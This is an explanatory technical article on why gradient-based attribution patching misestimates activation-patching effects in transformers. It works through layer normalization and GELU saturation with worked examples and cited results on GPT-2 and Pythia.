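# Layer normalization and other nonlinearities as obstacles to linear estimates of patching effects

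## What does a gradient-based estimate of a patching effect assume?

Attribution patching quickly estimates which internal parts of a language model are responsible for a given behaviour. It approximates activation patching, a slower method in which a researcher replaces one internal value with the value from another prompt, runs the rest of the model again and records how much the output changes. Attribution patching skips the rerun and predicts the change from a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that internal value. The prediction is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly, so that doubling the change in the value doubles the change in the output, but it can be badly wrong if the response is curved.

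### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block changes the vector only by adding to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-block model that is the usual test model in this field, the residual stream has 768 entries at every token position.

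A block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. In symbols, it does the following to the residual vector x:

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = y + MLP(Norm(y))

The attention layer carries information between token positions. Each of its heads (GPT-2 Small has 12 per layer) computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then sums vectors from those positions, scaled by the weights. The heads run in parallel and their outputs add, so each head counts as a separate component. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to each of the resulting numbers (called neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the residual stream.

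Norm stands for layer normalization, which divides the residual vector by its spread before the layer receives it. The division affects only the layer's input, so x itself goes into the addition unchanged. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more, and a final matrix converts the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability for that token.

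A head's output is added to the residual stream, so replacing the output a with a + δ changes the stream at that point by exactly δ, the patch difference. The effect is hard to predict only because of the layers between that point and the logits.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

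To find out where in the model the choice of name happens, one needs a second prompt that differs in that respect and in as little else as possible. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the gradient method, pairs a clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with a corrupted one, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". One name has changed, and with it the right answer. Activation patching then takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out in this order:

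1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one activation with its stored clean value, let all later layers recompute, and record the metric once more.

The patching effect is the metric in the third run minus the metric in the second. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the difference in the metric between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean answer. Anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, is the same in every run and cancels out.

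Nanda applied the procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, patching one layer and one position at a time. Patching the position of the second subject, the one name that differs, restored the clean answer in the early layers, while in the late layers patching the last position of the prompt restored it. The shift occurred around layers 7 and 8.

Each of these measurements costs a full run of the model. For whole layers in a small model that is affordable. For single neurons in a large one it is not: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. (They count a neuron separately at every token position.)

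### From a rerun to a slope

Fix the prompt to patch and pick one component. Write a for its activation in that run and a + δ for the value to put in its place. Let f(v) be the metric that results when the component has the value v and all later layers recompute. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a).

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve f with its tangent at a:

f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a) · δ.

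The attribution patching estimate is the last term, which is the dot product of the patch difference and the gradient. This estimate can differ from the exact effect. For example, if f(v) = v², a = 1 and δ = 1, the exact effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2.

The gradient-based estimate saves computation because the gradient does not depend on any patched run. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule backward from the metric through the layers, computing the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation along the way. One backward pass therefore yields the gradient for every head, neuron and residual vector in the model. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give the two values of each activation. The estimate for each component then requires only subtracting these values to get δ, multiplying δ by the gradient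 elementwise, and summing the products.

Nanda estimates the compute needed for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, on a 100-token prompt. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. This is a 30,000-fold speedup, although Nanda concedes that a cleverer search with exact patches would reduce it.

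Because the estimate is linear, the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates for heads in different layers do not add this way, because the later head's activation depends on the earlier head's.

Nanda proposed the method as a way to screen components by ranking them all by their estimates, then checking the top of the list with real patches. An overestimate wastes one check, but a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero is never checked.

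### Which run supplies the gradient

Authors differ on which prompt to patch. Nanda patches clean values into the corrupted run, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which introduced relevance patching, patches values from what it calls the patch prompt into the run on the original prompt and computes gradients on the original. Kramár and colleagues likewise patch corrupted values into the clean run. In all three cases, the gradient comes from the run being patched, and δ points from the activation in that run to its replacement.

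The direction of the patch affects both the exact effect and the estimate. In the example above, patching from 1 to 2 has an exact effect of 3 and an estimate of 2. Patching from 2 to 1 has an exact effect of −3 and an estimate of −4, because the slope is taken at the steeper end of the curve. In a real model, even the exact effects can differ in size between the two directions, since all the other activations come from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an output that requires both component A and component B. Patching a clean A into the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but patching a corrupted A into the clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, the pattern reverses. An estimate should therefore be compared with exact patches in the same direction.

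A gradient from the midpoint between the two values would give exactly 3 and −3 in the example. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two choices and finds the midpoint estimate closer to the actual effect at most of the places tested inside the network. It also notes that the adequacy of the first-order approximation is still on the field's list of open problems. For single components, the midpoint method loses the advantage of a single backward pass, because each component needs its own run with its activation moved halfway.

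### The error and what keeps it small

The error is the part of the curve that the tangent leaves out, the Taylor remainder. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

E = Δ − ∇f(a) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at a, which describes how the slope changes with the activation. The first term is usually larger, and second-order corrections add it back to the estimate. The remainder, Φ(δ), has magnitude at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path of the patch. In the example, H is 2 and Φ is zero, so the error is ½ · 2 · 1² = 1, the difference between 3 and 2.

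Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measured the size of such errors. They scored edges, the connections between pairs of components, in a small model completing Python docstrings. Estimated and exact effects agreed only loosely (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line implied that the estimates were about twice the size of the exact effects. For one outlying edge, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and plotted the metric. The curve rose and then flattened, so a tangent at the clean value overestimated the effect. The model has no MLP layers, so GELU cannot be the cause. Averaging over more prompts does not reliably remove the errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to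 prompt.

The formula for E implies that the estimate is accurate when either the patch difference δ or the Hessian is small. The leading error grows with the square of δ while the estimate grows in proportion to δ, so halving δ roughly halves the relative error. A small Hessian means there is little curvature between the component and the metric, and if f is linear, the estimate is exact for a patch of any size.

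"Small" here means small relative to the residual vector δ is added to. Each layer divides that vector by its spread, so a δ of length 1 barely changes the layer's input when the residual vector has length 100 but can change it a lot when the length is 2. Nanda's tests on IOI fit this. The estimates matched exact patching well for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poorly for the entire residual stream and for the first MLP layer, which adds its output when the stream contains little else. Kramár and colleagues conclude that gradient methods suit fine-grained components such as heads and neurons, and that whole layers may need ordinary patching.

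Curvature depends partly on where one places the patch. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function instead of before it. This leaves the exact effect unchanged but improves the estimate, because the activation function's curvature no longer lies between the patched value and the metric. Most of the curvature, however, arises downstream of the activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full path from a neuron to the metric was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function across three model families, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

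A gradient-based estimate can fail because of the metric. Syed and colleagues point to KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have drifted from the unpatched ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero and so is every estimate, however strong the real effects are. The logit difference has no such minimum and is linear in the logits, which is one reason it is popular in this work.

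A component's direct effect on the output can oppose its indirect effect through later layers. If the two nearly cancel, as Kramár and colleagues observed for some neurons, even a small error in estimating the indirect effect can make the estimated total a tiny fraction of the true one.

### Where the curvature comes from

Nanda lists five nonlinear operations in a transformer: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of those weights with the vectors they combine, the activation function in the MLP neurons, layer normalization, and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities. Using the logit difference as the metric removes the last one. Many newer models add another by using gated MLP layers, in which each hidden value is the product of two functions of the same input. The attention softmax distorts the estimate most when a weight is close to 0 or 1,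 because the function is saturated there and its gradient gives almost no information about the effect of a large change. Kramár and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and linearizing only what follows, but this does not address normalization or the MLP layers.

The bigger surprise was that the estimates failed for patches to the residual stream near the end of the network. Nanda had expected them to be almost perfect there, because little apart from the final normalization and one matrix separates the residual stream from the logits. Nanda traced the failure to layer normalization.

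## How does layer normalization distort the estimate?

Layer normalization divides the residual vector by a number computed from that same vector. A patch therefore changes both the numerator and the denominator, and a gradient accounts for the change in the denominator only to first order. This approximation is good enough when the patch is small relative to the residual vector, but when the patch replaces the whole vector, the estimate can be far too small or have the wrong sign.

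### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a residual vector x with d entries, LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ and σ = √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε).

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β are learned weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. RMSNorm, which Llama and many other newer models use, leaves out the mean and usually β as well:

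RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, with r = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε).

Most of these steps don't distort a linear estimate. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, and β only adds a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that all three can be merged into the neighbouring layers in advance. Dividing by σ or r is different because the model has to compute a new value of σ or r for every token.

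Let x now stand for the vector after any subtraction of the mean, and ignore ε. The normalization scale is then |x|/√d, where |x| is the vector's length, and both versions reduce to √d · x/|x|. They keep the vector's direction and set its length to √d, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small. Since √d is constant, all of the difficulty comes from x/|x|.

### How one component affects every later layer

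Every head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the normalization scale depends on the sum. A component can therefore change the input of a later layer even if that layer's weights are zero in the direction the component writes to. For example, the residual vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a layer that uses only the first entry after normalization receives 3/5 = 0.6. If a component adds (0, 1), the first entry of the residual vector is still 3, but the length grows to 5.83 and the layer receives 0.51.

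Baroni and colleagues measured how much of each attention head's effect on the output of GPT-2 Small comes from changes in the layer normalization scale. They removed each head's output from the residual vector after the last block and computed the change in the logit of the correct next token, once with the scale recomputed and once with it held at its old value. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two results differed on average by 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap would probably be smaller for a logit difference. A change of scale multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it changes a large logit much more than it changes a small difference between two logits.

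Some neurons work mainly through the scale. Researchers call them confidence neurons. They sit in the last MLP layer and write long vectors that affect all the logits about equally. Such a vector does not favour any token, but it lengthens the residual vector, so the final normalization shrinks the differences between the logits and the model becomes less sure of its answer. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the model's prediction loss, but it had no effect in a copy that they had fine-tuned to run without layer normalization. (Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, though it did not silence them.)

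### The derivative of x/|x|

Suppose a patch adds a small vector δ to x, and write u for x/|x|, the vector of length 1 that points along x. The squared length of the new vector is

|x + δ|² = |x|² + 2 x·δ + |δ|².

If δ is small, the last term is negligible, and taking the square root gives

|x + δ| ≈ |x| + u·δ.

Dividing x + δ by this new length, and again dropping every term in which δ appears twice, gives

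(x + δ)/|x + δ| ≈ u + (δ − (u·δ)u)/|x|.

The derivative removes (u·δ)u, the part of δ along x, and divides the rest by |x|. As a matrix, it is (I − uuᵀ)/|x|.

Nanda explains both parts of this result geometrically. Moving along x increases the vector's length and the normalization scale in the same proportion, so the normalized vector doesn't change. Moving at right angles to x leaves the length unchanged to first order, so normalization acts as division by a constant in the derivative.

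The backward pass multiplies the gradient from later layers by the same matrix, which removes the gradient's component along x and divides the rest by |x|. When the residual vector affects the metric only through normalization, the gradient is therefore exactly orthogonal to that vector.

### Three patches in two dimensions

Let x = (3, 4), and let the metric be the sum of the two entries of x/|x|, which is to say a readout with weights (1, 1). The normalized vector is (0.6, 0.8), so the metric starts at 1.4. Its gradient at x is

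((1, 1) − 1.4 · (0.6, 0.8))/5 = (0.032, −0.024).

The table compares the exact effect of three patches with the estimate, the dot product of δ and this gradient.

| Patch | δ | Normalized vector after the patch | Exact change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace x by (5, 0) | (2, −4) | (1, 0) | −0.40 | +0.16 |
| Double x | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Add (−8, 6) | (−8, 6) | (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.95 | −0.40 |

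Replacing x by (5, 0) swaps one vector of length 5 for another, as a patch to the whole residual stream might. The scale is 5 before and after, so the exact effect is the readout of δ divided by 5, or (2 − 4)/5 = −0.4. The change δ is the sum of (−1.2, −1.6), which lies along x, and (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to x. The derivative keeps only the perpendicular part, so the estimate omits the −0.56 contributed by the part along x and is +0.16.

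The estimate's positive sign is correct at the start of the patch. Along the straight line from (3, 4) to (5, 0), the metric rises to a peak of 1.414 a sixth of the way along, where the two entries are equal, and then falls to 1. From (5, 0) to (3, 4), the exact effect is +0.4 and the estimate is +0.8, which has the right sign but is twice as large.

Doubling x changes nothing, because normalization undoes it. The gradient agrees, since δ lies entirely along x.

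The vector (−8, 6) is at right angles to x and twice as long. The derivative keeps all of it and divides by the old scale, which gives (−8 + 6)/5 = −0.4. In fact the length of the residual vector grows from 5 to 11.18. The patch itself therefore contributes only −2/11.18 = −0.18, less than the estimate, but the contribution of the original x also falls, from 7/5 = 1.4 to 7/11.18 = 0.63. The estimate misses this second loss of 0.77 completely. A confidence neuron that writes at right angles to everything already in the residual stream would have the same problem: its first-order effect on the scale is zero, however long the vector it writes. (Holding the scale at 5 would repair the first case, spoil the second and leave the third as it is.)

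The estimate becomes more accurate as the patch shrinks. For a tenth of (−8, 6), the exact change is −0.066 and the estimate is −0.040. For a hundredth, they are −0.0043 and −0.0040. The patch of one tenth is only a fifth as long as x, but its estimate still has a large relative error because the readout (1, 1) points in almost the same direction as x. Turning x slightly barely changes this readout, so even a small change in the scale matters.

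### How large is too large?

Kramár and colleagues work out the error for x/|x| in general. Choose units in which the original vector has length 1. Let p be the part of the new vector along the original one, and q the part at right angles. The exact normalized vector is (p, q)/√(p² + q²), a point on the unit circle. The estimate is (1, q), a point on the line that touches the circle at the original vector. The distance between the two is

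error = √(2 + q² − 2(p + q²)/√(p² + q²)).

If the new vector has the same length as the old one and makes an angle θ with it, the error simplifies to 1 − cos θ. As a fraction of the distance the normalized vector actually moves, the error is sin(θ/2): 9% at 10 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and 71% at 90 degrees. If δ is at right angles to x and t times as long as x, the error is √(1 + t²) − 1. For t = 0.1, that is 5% of the true movement, and the percentage is roughly proportional to t when t is small. These figures are for the normalized vector as a whole, and the error for a single readout can be smaller or larger, as the example showed.

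Whether a patch is small also depends on its position in the prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer, nearly ten times the length at other positions. A patch difference of length 100 is then about 3% of the residual vector's length at the first token but more than a quarter of it elsewhere.

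### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

Nanda argues that normalization should not matter much for small patches. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. On any given prompt, most of the residual stream's content is unrelated to the behaviour under study, so a head that helps choose between "John" and "Mary" writes a vector with only a few percent of its length along x. The derivative removes almost none of this vector, so normalization acts like division by a constant.

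This argument depends on δ being unrelated to x, but a patch to the whole residual stream breaks that condition. If x′ is the new residual vector, then δ = x′ − x, which includes −x. If x and x′ have the same length and are perpendicular, as two random vectors nearly would be, the cosine of the angle between δ and x is −0.71 regardless of dimension. Real prompt pairs share most of their words, so x and x′ usually point in more similar directions. That makes δ shorter, but δ still has a part along x that the derivative removes.

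The condition also fails for components that supply much of the residual stream, such as the first MLP layer (usually called MLP0). Replacing MLP0's output replaces a large part of x.

Even a perpendicular patch gives an inaccurate estimate if it is large. The vector (−8, 6) was at a right angle to x, and its estimate was still less than half the true effect. A random patch is nearly orthogonal to x, so it causes little first-order change in the scale, but the second-order change remains and grows with the square of |δ|/|x|.

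### What Nanda measured in GPT-2 Small

Nanda ran both kinds of patching on IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small and plotted the estimates against the exact effects. One set of plots covered large activations: the residual stream at the start of each block and the output of each attention and MLP layer. Another covered each head's queries, keys, attention weights, values and final output.

Only the estimates for the residual stream and MLP0 were bad, and a map of the residual stream estimates still showed roughly where the important information was. The estimates were good for every part of the heads, whether Nanda patched a head at all positions together or one position at a time.

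Relative size explains this pattern fairly well, but Nanda gives a second reason for MLP0. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to extend the embedding (the token's original vector), so later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the embedding itself. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and we have no reason to expect the model to behave smoothly on the line between two tokens' embeddings. A linear estimate would then do badly at MLP0 even without normalization.

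One odd result among the heads involved GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which change their attention and take over when one of the heads that normally copy the right name stops working. These adjustments largely cancel out over the full step from the corrupted to the clean value, but not partway through. The gradient can therefore give a backup head a large effect that would not appear in an exact patch. Nanda is content with this because it highlights heads that matter to the circuit but that exact patching would miss.

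These plots come from one task and one small model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later computed the correlation between estimates and exact effects on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for the residual stream and 0.20 for MLP outputs. The MLP correlation is lower than Nanda's account of those layers would suggest. A single badly estimated layer may explain this, since it can greatly lower a correlation, and their plots also show the estimate failing at MLP0.

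Across all eight models, scores for the residual stream never exceeded 0.75, while scores for attention outputs reached at least 0.88 in six. The exceptions were GPT-2 Large, at 0.46, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, at 0.40. Nanda's finding about the residual stream has held up well, but the finding that estimates for attention outputs are reliable may not hold for larger models.

### Patches near the last layer

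Nanda was surprised that the estimates failed even for patches late in the residual stream, where little computation remains except the final normalization. The derivative of that normalization shows why they failed.

Let f(x) be the logit difference that results from the residual vector x after the last block, leaving aside the constant that β contributes. Multiplying x by any positive number does not change f, so the gradient is perpendicular to x and ∇f · x = 0. The estimate for replacing x by x′ is then ∇f · (x′ − x) = ∇f · x′. If the two vectors have the same length and the angle between them is θ, this works out as follows:

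exact effect = f(x′) − f(x)

estimate = f(x′) − cos θ · f(x)

The estimate subtracts too little of the old value. In the first two-dimensional case, f(x) was 1.4, f(x′) was 1 and cos θ was 0.6, so the estimate is 1 − 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.16, as before.

The error depends on the metric as well as the angle. In an IOI pair, the logit difference might go from −3 in the corrupted run to 3 in the clean run, an exact effect of 6. The estimate is close at an angle of 30 degrees, 3 + 0.87 · 3 = 5.6, but at 90 degrees it is 3, half the true value. If the metric is instead the logit of "Mary" alone, and it rises from 15 to 18, the exact effect is 3 but the estimate at 30 degrees is 18 − 0.87 · 15 = 5. The error is (1 − cos θ) times the metric's value before the patch, so a metric that starts out large gives a large error even if the patch barely changes it.

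If a patch reverses the logit difference exactly, as from −3 to 3, the final normalization by itself therefore removes at most half of the effect, as long as the angle is no more than 90 degrees. (The loss can be larger if the old value is further from zero than the new one.) That error is serious but falls well short of the complete breakdown Nanda describes. The location of the patches may explain part of the difference. Nanda patched the residual stream at the start of each block, so even the latest patch passed through one attention layer, one MLP layer and their two normalizations before reaching the final normalization. Normalization may also contribute less to the error than Nanda thought, since Baroni and colleagues found no improvement in residual stream estimates in a version of GPT-2 Small without it.

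### Many normalizations in a row

GPT-2 Small normalizes the residual stream twice in each of its 12 blocks and once at the end, so a patch at the start of the first block passes through 25 normalizations at its own position. Attention also carries the patch's effects to later positions, where they pass through more normalizations.

The chain rule computes the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all these steps, each taken at the values from the unpatched run. This causes two kinds of error. First, each normalization in the estimate uses the old scale and direction of x, although the patch has changed both. Second, an error in the estimate of one layer's output carries into the estimate for the next layer.

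The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* discusses the effect of adding a vector v to the residual stream partway through a model. The residual vector at a later layer is still a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, which is why people call the stream linear. But adding v changes what every subsequent layer writes, so the new sum isn't the old sum plus v, or even the old sum plus some simple function of v. The note attributes this mainly to normalization and the nonlinear function inside the MLP layers.

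Small errors in the scale can compound along such a path. Suppose a signal must pass through five layers in sequence, each linear apart from normalization, and the patch makes each scale 10% larger than the estimate assumes. The signal then arrives at 1/1.1⁵, or about 62%, of its estimated strength. Signals that bypass some of the layers through the residual stream lose less.

The errors do not always pile up in one direction, however. For two functions in sequence, the second derivative of the whole is

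(g ∘ h)″ = g″(h) · (h′)² + g′(h) · h″.

The first term is the curvature of the later function and the second is the curvature of the earlier one, each weighted by the slope of the other function. More layers add more such terms, and some of them cancel because they can be positive or negative.

Depth is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the error. Nanda expects estimates to become less reliable the further the patch is from the metric, which need not be computed at the end of the model. Using the activation of a neuron in a middle layer as the metric, for example, would shorten the distance. But when Zhang and Wang computed the expected relative error for the most important heads of Pythia-410M on IOI, it peaked in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where the heads that carry out the task are located, rather than in the earliest layers.

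Zhang and Wang also give normalization a smaller role than Nanda does, counting it among the nearly linear steps on the way to the logits, at least for the inputs it normally receives. For heads and neurons, this is consistent with the derivation above. The curvature of x/|x| falls as 1/|x|², so normalization is nearly linear when a single component's patch difference is added to a long residual vector. If that is right, most of the curvature that distorts the estimates for heads and neurons comes from the attention and MLP layers.

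## How do GELU and gated MLP layers distort the estimate?

A patch that barely changes the normalization scale can still switch an MLP neuron on or off. In GPT-2 Small, the normalized vector has length 27.7. A patch perpendicular to the residual vector and one-twentieth as long moves the normalized vector by about 1.4, and normalization causes an error of only 2.5% in the estimate of that movement. But if a neuron's input weights have length 3.6 and point the same way as the patch, the neuron's input rises by about 5, enough to switch it from fully off to fully on. A gradient describes the neuron's response only near its starting value, so the estimate can miss neurons that the patch switches on and overstate the effect of switching others off. Gated MLP layers add another error because they multiply two functions of the same input, and a gradient omits the effect of changing both together.

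### GELU and SiLU

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the activation function that GPT-2 uses:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here z is the neuron's input, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For large positive z, Φ(z) is almost 1, so the output is almost z. For large negative z, the output is almost 0. In between, the curve dips to −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then bends upward. This makes GELU a smooth version of ReLU, an older activation function that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

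The product rule gives the slope:

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z · φ(z)

where φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ. The slope is near 0 on the far left, 0.5 at z = 0 and near 1 on the far right. (It overshoots slightly on both sides, to −0.13 and 1.13.) The second derivative, which *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) works out as φ(z)(2 − z²), is 0.80 at z = 0 but only −0.03 at z = ±3. GELU therefore consists of two nearly straight pieces with a bend between them.

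SiLU, which many newer models use, replaces Φ with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), with slope SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + z · σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel note that z · σ(1.702z) approximates GELU well, so SiLU is roughly GELU stretched 1.7 times horizontally and vertically. SiLU flattens more slowly on the left, and its slope at z = −6 is about the same as GELU's at z = −3.

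### Patches across the bend

Suppose a patch raises a GELU neuron's input from −3 to 2. The output goes from −0.004 to 1.954, a change of +1.96. The slope at −3 is 0.0013 − 0.0133 = −0.012, and multiplying it by the step of 5 gives an estimated change of −0.06. The estimate has the wrong sign, but more importantly, it is almost zero.

| Change in the neuron's input | Exact change in the output | Gradient estimate |
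|---|---|---|
| −3 to 2 | +1.96 | −0.06 |
| 2 to −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 |
| 0 to 1 | +0.84 | +0.50 |

Reversing the patch gives an overestimate. The slope at 2 is 1.09, and the estimate applies that slope to the whole step, although the output stops falling once the input is well below zero. The shorter patch from 1 to 0 gives a smaller overestimate. The slope falls from 1.08 at 1 to 0.5 at 0, so the estimate is 29% too large. The estimate is accurate when the patch stays where the curve is nearly straight. From 3 to 4, the exact change is 1.00 and the estimate is 1.01.

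SiLU behaves in the same way. For the patch from −3 to 2, the exact change is +1.90 and the estimate is −0.44.

### Saturation and the components it hides

The linear estimate fails for the patch from −3 to 2 because the patch starts in GELU's negative tail, where the function is saturated, or nearly flat. Nanda groups this tail with attention weights close to 0 or 1.

Saturation affects the estimate for every component that feeds the neuron. Suppose an attention head in layer 5 writes a vector that switches on a neuron in layer 8, and the neuron raises the logit of the right answer. The backward pass computes the head's gradient by multiplying the slopes along the path, including the neuron's slope of −0.012. The path therefore adds almost nothing to the head's estimate, however much the neuron raises the logit. If this is the head's only route to the logits, the head ranks near the bottom,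 where nobody would check it with an exact patch.

The direction of the patch determines which neurons the estimate misses. If a neuron is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, patching clean values into the corrupted run starts where the activation function is flat, so the estimate is close to zero. Patching corrupted values into the clean run starts where the function is steep, and the estimate is nearly three times too large in the example above. These errors are swapped for neurons that are on only in the corrupted run, so neither direction gives accurate estimates for all neurons.

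Nanda guesses that saturation distorts a linear estimate most in circuits where a few MLP neurons matter a great deal, and that the estimate may still work if the behaviour depends on many neurons, most of them unsaturated and few of them feeding one another.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, observed saturation on a real connection between two components in the IOI task. They moved the activation in a straight line from its clean to its corrupted value and computed the gradient of the loss at points along the line. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line and varied noticeably only in between. An estimate from the clean end would therefore give the connection almost no importance, although the activation changes a lot. The gradient depends on everything between the connection and the loss, so attention, as well as MLP neurons, may contribute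 to the near-zero values.

Using gradients from further along the path improves the estimate. For the GELU patch from −3 to 2, the slope at the midpoint gives +0.66, which has the right sign but is only a third of the true size. Averaging the slopes at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 gives +1.96, which matches the true effect to two decimal places. This requires five separate runs for each component, whereas the midpoint gradient requires one. Adding a second-order correction at the starting point makes the estimate worse here, moving it from −0.06 to −0.45, because the curvature at −3 is slightly negative.

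A neuron's estimate can be too low even when the neuron is not saturated. Kramár and colleagues patched neurons after the activation function, so the neuron's own GELU could not be the cause, and still found some serious underestimates. They highlight three neurons whose estimates improved when they blocked the gradient through one later layer at a time. For two of these, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effect must have cancelled most of the direct one. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

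### What the activation function costs

The exact effect is the same whether one patches a neuron before or after its activation function, so comparing the errors of the two estimates shows how much error that function adds.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors at both places in two Pythia models, which use GELU. They replaced one token of each prompt with a random one, patched individual neurons, and compared the estimated and exact changes in the log-probability of the correct next token.

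| Model | Median relative error, patch before GELU | Median relative error, patch after GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

A single GELU therefore accounts for about 30 percentage points of error. All the later layers together account for the remaining 4% to 6%, at least when the patch changes only one neuron.

This seems to contradict Zhang and Wang's finding that the curvature of the whole path from neuron to metric is much larger than that of the activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Two things may explain the difference. Curvature describes the bend at a single point, whereas saturation depends on how far the patch goes: at −3 GELU has almost no curvature, yet the estimate for a patch to 2 fails completely. The comparison also used the activation function's second derivative by itself. Write M for the metric as a function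 of the neuron's output. The curvature with respect to the neuron's input is then

M″ · GELU′(z)² + M′ · GELU″(z).

GELU″ contributes to the total only after being multiplied by M′, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric, which varies greatly between neurons. GELU″ alone could therefore correlate poorly with the total even if GELU contributed most of it. The median errors are a better guide to where to patch a neuron, and they clearly favour patching after the activation function.

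That choice removes only the patched neuron's own GELU. A patch to a head's output or to the residual stream still passes through the GELUs of every later MLP layer, and a large patch can push many neurons across the bend in the GELU curve at once.

### The first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small

MLP0, where Nanda found such poor estimates, combines several of these difficulties. Nanda suggests that it acts as an extended embedding because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, and MLP0 helps to separate the two roles. Zhang and Nanda observe that MLP0 strongly affects GPT-2's outputs on any task, not just IOI.

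Patching MLP0 at the position of the changed name is therefore close to replacing the token itself. The patch goes from one name to the other in a single step, and later neurons that respond to only one of the names switch on or off.

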